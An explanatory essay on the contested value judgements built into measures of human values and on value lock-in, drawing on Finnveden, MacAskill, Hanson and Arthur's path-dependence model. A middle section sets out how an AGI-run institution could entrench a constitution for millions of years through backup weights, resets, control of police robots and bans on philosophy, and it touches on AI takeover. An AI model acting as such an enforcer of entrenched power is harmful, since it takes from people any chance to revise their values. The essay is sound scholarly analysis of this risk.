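# Value lock-in and the entrenchment of an early standard for measuring human values

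## What it means to measure human values

Governments, researchers and companies measure what people value to choose between policies, to track how well a society is doing and, more recently, to build AI systems that act on human values. They must decide what counts as a value, whom to ask and how to weigh the answers, and reasonable people make these decisions differently. If one set of decisions spreads early and becomes the common standard, it may become entrenched, meaning that its users find it hard to replace even when many of them would prefer another. Value lock-in, a far more extreme possibility, is an event after which powerful actors can only ever hold values from a much smaller set than before. Many standards have lasted for decades, but there is no confirmed case of lock-in that lasts indefinitely, though advanced AI might make an early choice last far longer than any past standard.

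Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they have to infer them from what people say, choose or do. Two researchers who study the same people can arrive at different figures because they started from different assumptions.

### Values, preferences, norms and well-being

A value is a fairly steady view of what is good or important, such as honesty or independence. Psychologists who survey values, such as Shalom Schwartz, ask people how much these things matter to them. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as tea over coffee or a bus subsidy over a tax cut. A person's preferences can conflict with her values, as when a smoker who values her health prefers to have another cigarette. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, and people follow many norms they don't care about. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. People knowingly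 give up some of their well-being for their values, as a whistleblower may.

Researchers who measure one of these and report another have made a judgement, often without noticing. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova describes economists who define well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, as revealed by willingness to pay, and so see nothing to justify. She reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" This definition of well-being is a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life or a society go well, and reasonable people disagree about it.

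### From an idea to a number

Social scientists call a property a construct if they can't observe it directly and must infer it from indicators. Well-being is a construct, and researchers must first decide which version of it to measure. Alexandrova finds three in psychology: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which means strengths such as competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice limits what a study can find. Researchers who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire will miss people who complain constantly but are doing well, and those who measure mood will miss tormented artists who are flourishing. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether or not that result holds up, a government that asks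 if economic growth makes people better off may get opposite answers from the two measures.

The next step is to choose indicators. Some researchers measure child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Alexandrova remarks that none of them claims these statistics are child well-being itself, and that they usually don't define it. Their choice of statistics still reflects a view of what a good childhood needs.

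Someone then has to choose the respondents. Between 2010 and 2012 the UK Office for National Statistics asked the country "What matters to you?" and invited comments on its draft list of the domains of well-being, mainly through an online questionnaire. The final measure combined happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with objective indicators such as life expectancy. Alexandrova regards this as an honest effort, but she would also bring together scholars, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who use it and a representative sample of the people it affects. She concedes that it is hard to decide how many of each to invite. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) make a similar point to AI researchers in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*. They think no benchmark (a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing AI systems) can measure how ethical a system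 is. They would rather researchers talked about values instead of ethics, because someone then has to state which values are meant and whose values they are.

The remaining decisions are how much weight to give each part and how to combine the parts. Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and its statisticians have scored both from 0 to 10 on personal autonomy and social ties. Policy P scores 9 on autonomy and 4 on ties, Policy Q scores 5 on autonomy and 9 on ties, and everyone accepts these scores.

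| Weight on autonomy | Weight on social ties | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.8 |

If w is the weight on autonomy, P scores 4 + 5w and Q scores 9 − 4w, so P ranks higher than Q only if w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Better data might correct any of the four scores, but the government could not use more data about P and Q to determine whether w should be 0.7 or 0.3, because w expresses how much autonomy matters relative to social ties.

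The government could ask the public what the weights should be. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents give autonomy a weight of 0.7 and 40 per cent give it 0.3. If officials follow the majority, they use 0.7 and pick P. If they average everyone's weights, they use 0.54 and pick Q, which scores 6.84 to P's 6.70. Even with the survey results, officials still need to decide how much a minority's opinion should count.

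Adding up the scores is also a choice. A weighted sum allows a high score on one dimension to make up for a very low score on another. With a weight of 0.7 on autonomy, a policy that scores 10 for autonomy and 0 for ties gets 7.0 and beats Q. A government that judged each policy by its lower score would pick Q, by 5 to 4, without using weights.

Facts do have some bearing on weights. In Alexandrova's example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to child well-being because they knew how institutions harm orphans. Findings about loneliness might similarly persuade someone to give social ties more weight, though they would not determine the exact weight.

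### Why the weights stay in dispute

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that, for some concepts, people will never settle such questions the way they settle questions about the boiling point of water. No argument can end these disputes, but he considered them genuine because each side has respectable arguments and evidence.

Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no official judges and no fixed season. The champions are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. All of them take the same earlier players as their example, and each can cite facts to show that it carries on their style. But they weigh the features of that style differently, and he saw no general principle for deciding between them.

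Gallie drew his conditions from the model. People use an essentially contested concept to credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, and people can rank the parts in different orders of importance without absurdity. It is also "open", meaning that changing circumstances will alter what counts as achieving it in ways that nobody can specify in advance. Those who use the concept know that others contest their use and have some grasp of the others' criteria. Gallie added two further conditions to answer the objection that such people may merely be using one word for different things. All users must acknowledge a common exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to keep its achievement alive or to develop it.

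Democracy was one of W. B. Gallie's examples of an essentially contested concept. Some people take it to mean mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and others continuous participation in political life. A researcher who wanted to score democracy would have to decide how much weight to give each meaning, and would therefore be taking a side in the disagreement.

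Gallie did not discuss autonomy or well-being, and he set the central concepts of ethics apart because they seemed uncontested in everyday use, so applying his account to measures of human values extends it. His point about how people rank a concept's parts fits these measures closely. His openness condition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a fixed formula, because even weights that everybody accepts today could become wrong as circumstances change.

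The related idea of a thick concept explains how judgements of this sort get into scientific work that looks purely descriptive. Philosophers call an evaluative concept thick when applying it also involves a good deal of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) gives kind, courageous, tactful and cruel as examples, in contrast to thin concepts such as good and right. Well-being is thick because it is good to have, and having it also means being in reasonable health and not being lonely or depressed.

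Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical hypothesis that contains a thick concept, such as "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Evidence can support or undermine the statistical relation, but the definition of well-being presupposes a value judgement. She warns that scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they hold such a view at all.

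An old remedy for value judgements in research is to state them as conditions: if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with less of it. Alexandrova traces this remedy to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. She objects that somebody must still choose which of many possible conditions to study, and that value judgements return at every stage of the work, including the practical details of the protocol. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the remedy. He replies that scientists could adopt the definition most of a community holds, or pick one simply because nobody has studied it yet, and that stating the condition keeps the assumption visible either way.

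Peters seems to be right about journal articles. Statisticians can truthfully report that P is better if autonomy carries a weight of 0.7, and readers who reject that weight can still accept the finding. But a minister who has to enact one policy cannot leave the weight open. Some comparisons avoid this problem, as Alexandrova also notes, because the result is the same under every conception being considered. If P had scored 9 on both dimensions, for example, Q could not have come out ahead under any weights. Where the result does depend on the conception, she wants the choice made through public deliberation.

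### Construct validity

Some measures fail on their own terms, regardless of any disagreement about values, and social scientists have developed tests for this. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into the debate on fair algorithms. The paper distinguishes construct validity from reliability, which means getting similar results from similar inputs. A New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the model was unreliable. Even a measure that gives consistent results can capture the wrong thing.

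Jacobs and Wallach's most instructive case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use models to find the patients who would gain most from extra support. Many of the models' designers reasoned that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. The resulting scores look plausible, so they have what Jacobs and Wallach call face validity. But they lack content validity, because cost depends on a patient's access to care as well as the patient's health. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a larger share. The scores were tracking something other than need, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Predictive validity was also weak, because Black and white patients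 with similar predicted costs differed in their actual health. The model widened the health gap, and Jacobs and Wallach count such consequences of use as part of validity. Their list also includes agreement with other validated measures (convergent validity) and support for substantively interesting hypotheses about the construct. They treat validity as a matter of degree and say researchers have to argue for it.

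In the health-care case, the scores could be checked against how ill the patients were. With a contested construct, people disagree about what to check the scores against. Some traditions therefore require a single agreed understanding of the construct before anyone can claim content validity. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical and ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring.

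Jacobs and Wallach discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for scoring the risk that an American defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, called it fair because a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Several researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both conditions when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about values, although they appeared to be arguing about mathematics, and that the mathematics hid this choice of values from the people most likely to be affected by it.

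A weakness of the validity tests is that an early standard supplies part of the evidence for judging its successors. To show convergent validity, researchers compare a new measure with established ones. They tend to distrust a new measure that disagrees with the old ones and to see little need for one that agrees. Jacobs and Wallach add that agreement proves little if the older measures share the same fault, as risk scores do when they all count arrests as crimes. In *Is Well-being a Number?* Alexandrova complains that psychologists test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or readily observable behaviour, and so turn the question of what well-being is into a technical one. Validity tests are less common in AI evaluation, where construct validity has received only limited attention, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

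### Protocols, standards and their uses

A measurement protocol is a fixed procedure for choosing whom to ask, what to ask and how to score the answers. The comparison of P and Q becomes a protocol once somebody writes down the two dimensions, the questions, the sample and the weight of 0.7. A protocol becomes a standard when many parties use it as a common reference.

A standard is de facto when people use it from habit or convenience, with no obligation to do so. Alexandrova observes that researchers often choose well-being measures for their ease of use or out of institutional and disciplinary inertia. A legal standard has the force of law or regulation, as do the rules for counting income in Britain's Universal Credit benefit. Human Rights Watch reported, as Jacobs and Wallach recount, that the system totalled wages over a rolling month, so £1,000 paid on 30 March and £1,000 paid on 29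 April could count as a monthly income of £2,000 and cost the claimant benefit. The claimant could not choose a different definition of monthly income, whereas a psychologist who dislikes a questionnaire can use another one.

A standard is normative when its content depends on a judgement about what is good, fair or important. A national well-being index is one example. The metre is not normative in this sense, and scientists have improved it without having to agree on what matters in life.

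There are still good reasons to want a common standard. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, gives several for measuring AI systems. Shared measures let laboratories replicate one another's results, buyers compare products, and regulators check compliance, where oversight would otherwise be "haphazard at best". Much of this carries over to human values. If one city weights autonomy at 0.7 and another at 0.3, the first can report 7.5 for P and the second 7.8 for Q, but the two figures can't be meaningfully compared. Fixing the weights in advance also prevents a minister from seeing the scores first and then announcing weights that favour the policy already chosen. Agencies that use the same questions can pool their data and plan together.

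People can compare results and coordinate as long as they use the same weights, even if those weights are wrong. Accountability also requires good weights, since a government judged by a poor measure is held responsible for the wrong things. But a shared protocol provides most of its benefits as soon as enough people use it, and they can start using it well before anyone has examined the judgement it contains.

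## What value lock-in is

People can usually replace a poor standard for measuring values, even if it takes decades, but after value lock-in they probably couldn't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) defined the term in *AGI and Lock-in* to ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans do, would allow somebody to fix a society's values for millions of years.

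### A definition in terms of uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there was "notable uncertainty" before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of their examples. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. All of these actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than they might once have adopted, and it is very unlikely, though not impossible, that any of them will ever leave that set. Permanent lock-in would last until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and colleagues also count lock-in that ends earlier, if it lasts for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

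By uncertainty, Finnveden and colleagues mean the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still can't predict things that are effectively random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Lock-in happens when an event narrows this observer's forecast. It doesn't happen just because someone less informed becomes more certain, as a visitor to a foreign country may become much more certain about its future by reading a newspaper.

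Older descriptions of lock-in refer to what people are able to change. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures" whose key features are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because they would then have to say who is able to change what. Suppose engineers build AI systems to run a government and design them to dislike any change to its laws. The systems could rewrite the laws in the sense that they have access to the text, but nothing would ever move them to do it. It is hard to say whether they are able to change the laws, but an observer can predict whether the laws will change without answering that question.

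### Persistent path-dependence and "value-lock"

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he finds the term awkward. Nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and other cases in which early events shape later ones. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" and sets three conditions for it. The effect must be path dependent, meaning it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. It must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

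The condition on persistence is easier to meet than it looks because it applies "in expectation". If a civilisation will last a million years, an effect with a one-in-twenty chance of lasting throughout, and which will otherwise vanish at once, has an expected duration of 50,000 years, or 5 per cent of the total, even though it will probably disappear. MacAskill's third condition, on value, excludes some cases that Finnveden and colleagues would call global value lock-in. One example is an event that settled for all time which of two religions the powerful follow, when nobody could tell which religion would lead to a better future.

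"Value-lock" is an earlier term with a much narrower meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used it to describe a risk of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Technology that relies on such a model may keep reproducing older, less inclusive attitudes after society's views have changed. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner and went back to create or update articles about past incidents. A model trained on an earlier copy of Wikipedia would have missed these changes. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up. They thought fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected text, might help if developers chose the text carefully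 and could test the result.

Value-lock ends when people stop using the model or its developer successfully updates it. Bender and colleagues wrote about technology that lags behind social change and made no claim about the values that powerful actors will hold in a million years.

### Persistence, convergence and drift

A custom can last a long time without being locked in. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years and practically no chance of surviving for a million. The imagined observer would never have expected such a custom to last, even though historians might describe it as permanent. An event can also lock something in without preserving any existing arrangement. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence. The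 winner's victory might make a large difference to how the future turns out even if its form of government later changed dramatically.

People may also come to share values because the arguments for them are good. If almost every society would reach the same values after enough thought, the observer would have predicted this from the start, and no event could have reduced the uncertainty. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions with philosophical ambitions might all converge in this way. If they do, the claim that people could stabilise many different sets of values holds only for institutions that refuse to pursue some philosophical questions. The definition handles a society that takes up moral reflection by luck, and then settles on its conclusions, less well. The uncertainty falls in this case, so the definition treats this society the same as one that rashly fixed its first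 guess. Finnveden and colleagues admit that this is a drawback. Lock-in is therefore not bad by definition, and anyone who objects to a particular case has to explain what is wrong with it.

Value drift is a gradual change in values that nobody chose, as when people's goals shift with age, hunger or social pressure. It works against lock-in. Drift is hard to tell apart from learning, because new information changes values too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some signs of drift in an AI system: its new aims plainly contradict its written values, an earlier copy of the system rejects a faithful summary of the new aims, or its conclusions depend on the order in which it encountered the arguments. They warn that an institution could use the same checks to block changes that come from reflection.

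### A dictator, a cycle of regimes and the US Constitution

A hypothetical dictator who rules the whole world with an obedient army could hold free elections but never will. If lock-in means that nobody can change the system, his regime doesn't qualify, because he can change it. MacAskill rejects this "cannot escape" definition because it leaves out such cases, which he considers central to the idea. Under the definition by Finnveden and colleagues, the dictator's values are locked in if the observer is nearly certain that neither he nor any successor will abandon them. If studying moral philosophy might later change his mind, they are not locked in yet. MacAskill would still count his rise as persistent path-dependence, since dictators often want to entrench their power and seldom have to face opposing arguments.

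A society that cycles among a few regimes is hard to classify if lock-in is defined as an unchanging state. Suppose an observer thinks ten regimes are equally likely to be in power 10,000 years from now. Then something happens that leaves three of them replacing one another forever. Nobody can say which of the three will be in power in a given year, but the number of possibilities has fallen from ten to three, so the society is locked in to the cycle. One could instead count the whole cycle as unchanging, but MacAskill warns that a loose enough description would then also cover a pleasant, open society that lasted for thousands of years, which few people would call locked in.

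The US Constitution has been in force for more than two centuries, but Americans can amend it, as they did to abolish slavery, so it has so far persisted without being locked in. MacAskill thinks the Founders might turn out to have had an extremely lasting effect if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions built on their liberal ideas. But an observer in 1787 could hardly have predicted that victory. Under the definition by Finnveden and colleagues, it would make more sense to date the lock-in to the later period, when the outcome became predictable, even though the values were much older.

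### Whether early effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything done today could have such lasting effects. MacAskill says an action's effects have "washed out" by a certain time if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any later time. History has many examples that support this doubt. The Nazis said their Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but the old religion gradually returned after his death.

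MacAskill replies that change in the past does not guarantee change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. This shows that constant change can end, but the ball stops because of friction, and the comparison does not identify what would act like friction in society. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At one in a thousand per year, the probability passes 99 per cent within 5,000 years. This argument assumes that such states exist.

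A reader commenting on MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* made an argument that needs fewer assumptions. Technological, economic and demographic changes cause much of the change in values and institutions, so if they slow down greatly after a period of rapid transformation, values and institutions should change more slowly too. But slower change still falls short of lock-in, as the example of the custom with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending shows.

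People who raise the wash-out objection often make an exception for human extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Preventing extinction would therefore mainly affect who occupies this part of the universe. And anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run is predicting that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another. This is a fair reply to people who make these exceptions, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who applies the wash-out objection consistently.

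In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a mathematical version of the problem. If an action has infinitely many good and bad effects, scattered at random, their running total never settles, and the ratio of good to bad may approach the same limit whatever the person did. He adds that even a tiny credence in a universe where this happens ruins calculations of long-term expected value. His argument threatens MacAskill's condition on value but has no bearing on whether a regime could last for a million years.

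### How AGI might hold values in place

Finnveden and colleagues list what has brought down past governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, internal rebellion, and new technologies that favoured new values, such as the printing press, which helped spread Protestantism. They argue that a dominant institution with AGI could guard against all of these. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

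MacAskill restates their central argument with the example of a hegemon, a single dominant power, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The hegemon would do the following:

1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, engineers could design all military and police robots to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in unclear cases and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
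3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original AGI to check that later versions, which have learned new things, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A constitution applied by an AGI could also contain a measurement protocol. If the protocol required the government to rank policies with a weight of 0.7 on personal autonomy, the AGI could keep applying that weight long after everyone who chose it had died.

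Storing the goals is the easier part, because digital error correction makes copying mistakes extremely unlikely even over millions of years. It is harder to ensure that an AGI keeps its goals as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to many copies that have heard the evidence in different orders. If the institution still feared goal drift, it could ban philosophy or even halt technological progress.

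They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI, but they believe lock-in requires solving only a relatively simple version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since a stagnant society could achieve this. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

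This method doesn't require a single power to rule the world. MacAskill notes that individual countries could use it at home, and that two countries could build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them if each could verify what the other's AGIs were designed to do.

### Immortal rulers and Hanson's objection

Leaders might also keep their values in place by staying alive. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted indefinitely. Medical advances might also let rulers live on in their own bodies.

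Evidence about how much death has mattered is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggested that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

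In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values during their lives. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and decays. Hanson can also easily imagine immortals who compete with one another and never come under a single ruler. He finds only one scenario in the book that might produce a takeover, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it.

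The proposal by Finnveden and colleagues relies on more than living for ever, which Hanson rightly says is not enough to lock in values. An institution run by AGI could do something like restoring its founders from a backup to inspect its current leaders, which a city cannot do. Hanson doubts that an AGI's values would be a separate module that stays fixed while the rest of it learns. Finnveden and colleagues share some of this doubt, so they propose resets and supervision. Nobody has tested whether those checks would work over long periods.

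The objection about takeover is harder to answer. When they discuss disruption, Finnveden and colleagues assume either a dominant institution or an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers. MacAskill's later essay gives a reason to expect a dominant institution. If AI progress speeds itself up enough, a small lead could quickly become a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks that progress will be slower, or that rivals will copy it quickly, has little reason to accept this argument.

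Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, so he sets aside lock-in that lasts "forever". Finnveden and colleagues can accept this, because they count lock-in that lasts for millions of years. Hanson also points out that competition might spread the "fittest" values without anyone taking over. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to restrain such competition and protect a long period of moral reflection, but Hanson fears that those institutions could themselves cause lock-in.

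### Designed successors, self-modification and concentrated power

Values can outlast the people who hold them if those people control what their successors want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely support him, so he would not need to watch them. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, parents and designers who pass on the views of their own time could accidentally end it.

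People may also learn to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. In MacAskill's example, a religious zealot chooses to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever shake it. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they find racism or communism abhorrent. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep having that wish. MacAskill is concerned about people who make such changes and also hold power for an extremely long time.

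Concentrated power removes the rivals who might force a change. A world government would face no foreign competition. A world dictator would never have to justify his views, and MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictator are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. The distribution of power could also become fixed while many groups still hold some, if defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it. He thinks defence is more likely than not to have this advantage between star systems, in which case whoever first acquired a star could keep it indefinitely. He does not regard secure territory as lock-in by itself, because ideas can still spread when borders don't move.

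### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers don't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds to their life expectancy faster than they age. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to stay in power forever. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process and note that the rulers could also postpone deciding which values to fix.

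Each stage in this sequence is twice as long as the one before. Even so, whether the rulers last for ever depends on how their risk of losing power changes from stage to stage. The table compares rulers who face a 10 per cent risk at every stage with rulers who start at 10 per cent and halve their risk each time.

| Stages completed | Total years | Chance of surviving if the risk stays at 10% | Chance of surviving if the risk halves |
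|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk per stage is constant, a regime's chance of survival falls towards zero, but if the risk halves at each stage, the chance levels off at about 81 per cent. MacAskill states the general condition in terms of the hazard rate h(t), the risk of losing power at time t for a regime that has survived until then. The chance of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds), which stays above zero for ever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. For that, the hazard has to fall faster than 1/t in the long run. A regime that doesn't meet this condition could still last a very long time. Even with a constant 10 per cent risk at each stage, it would have a 12 per cent chance of lasting more than ten million years, which is long enough for Finnveden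 and colleagues to call it lock-in. It is difficult to justify the assumption that each stage can be twice as long as the last without becoming riskier.

### MacAskill's estimate for this century

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance is 2,500. A one-in-three chance that events this century settle which value it will be reduces the expected variance by a third, to about 1,667. The variance would fall by about the same amount if events were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. His figure could therefore describe many partial changes, and is not a one-in-three probability of lock-in. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction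 or AI systems taking power from humanity.

He presents the figure as his own view and shows no calculation. He bases it on the mechanisms above, the long record of rulers trying to entrench themselves, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 essay he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast at the time was a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. He also thinks advanced AI would more likely than not bring explosive technological and industrial growth, and in his forum post he put the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. These numbers concern the arrival of the technology, not how likely an AGI-run institution is to keep its goals for a million years. Readers who doubt that it could will arrive at a much smaller figure than a third.

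## Why an early standard is hard to replace

A standard for measuring values could become hard to replace without AGI or a dictator, simply because many people already use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how this can happen, using a model in which people choose between two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. He called the result lock-in, but it is much weaker than value lock-in, because it means only that nobody new chooses the losing technology as long as conditions stay the same.

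### Arthur's model with numbers

Suppose research teams choose, one after another, between two protocols for measuring well-being, A and B. Half of the teams prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A team gets an intrinsic payoff of 10 from the protocol it prefers and 8 from the other. Each earlier adopter of a protocol adds 0.1 to its payoff, because there are more results to compare with. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, illustrates Arthur's model with these figures. If a teams have already adopted A and b teams have adopted B, the payoffs are:

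| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Team that prefers A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Team that prefers B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

At first every team picks its favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A team that prefers B will choose A once 8 + 0.1a is greater than 10 + 0.1b, which happens when A leads by more than 20. From then on both kinds of team choose A, and its lead can only grow. The same is true of B if it gets 21 ahead. Until then the lead follows a random walk, which takes 21², or 441, arrivals on average to reach 21 in either direction, assuming that teams keep to their favourite when the payoffs are equal. One protocol will almost certainly win, but nobody can predict which from the teams' preferences alone, because the outcome depends on the order in which the teams arrive.

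If A gets 21 ahead after 441 adoptions, it has 231 adopters and B has 210. The next team that prefers B would get a payoff of 31.1 from A and 31.0 from B, so it chooses A. A new protocol with no adopters would need an intrinsic payoff above 33.1 to attract a team that prefers A, although A's intrinsic payoff to that team is only 10. After another 100 adoptions of A, the new protocol would need more than 43.1.

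A funder who wanted to rescue B would have to act quickly. When A is 21 ahead, a team that prefers B would adopt it for a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1. After 100 more adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1. Arthur (1983) used an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and warned that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones may drive out the dominant one.

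The model also gives a rough estimate of how much an early start helps. The table shows the probability that A still wins if B's developers recruit some teams before A is available and the rest then arrive at random.

| B's head start | 50% of teams prefer A | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10 teams | 26% | 89% | 99% |
| 20 teams | 2% | 18% | 33% |

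Without a head start, even a small majority nearly always gets the protocol it prefers. Chance matters most when opinion is almost evenly divided, as it may well be on how to weigh autonomy against social ties. But if B starts 20 teams ahead, it wins two times out of three even when 60 per cent of the teams prefer A.

Neither protocol is better for everyone in this version, but Arthur also considered a case in which one is. Every adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B at the start, and each adoption adds 0.1 to A or 0.3 to B. With more than 30 users, B would be better than A with the same number, but nobody ever adopts B because each person in turn does better by choosing A.

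### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of this process is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a machine whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other inventors soon found ways to avoid the jams altogether, and some sold a layout called "Ideal", whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

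When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. This gave offices a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and new typists a reason to learn the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David named three causes: a keyboard is of little use without a typist who knows it, a layout becomes cheaper to use as it spreads, and people cannot easily recover what they have invested in a skill. Manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew because it was cheaper to change a keyboard than to retrain a typist.

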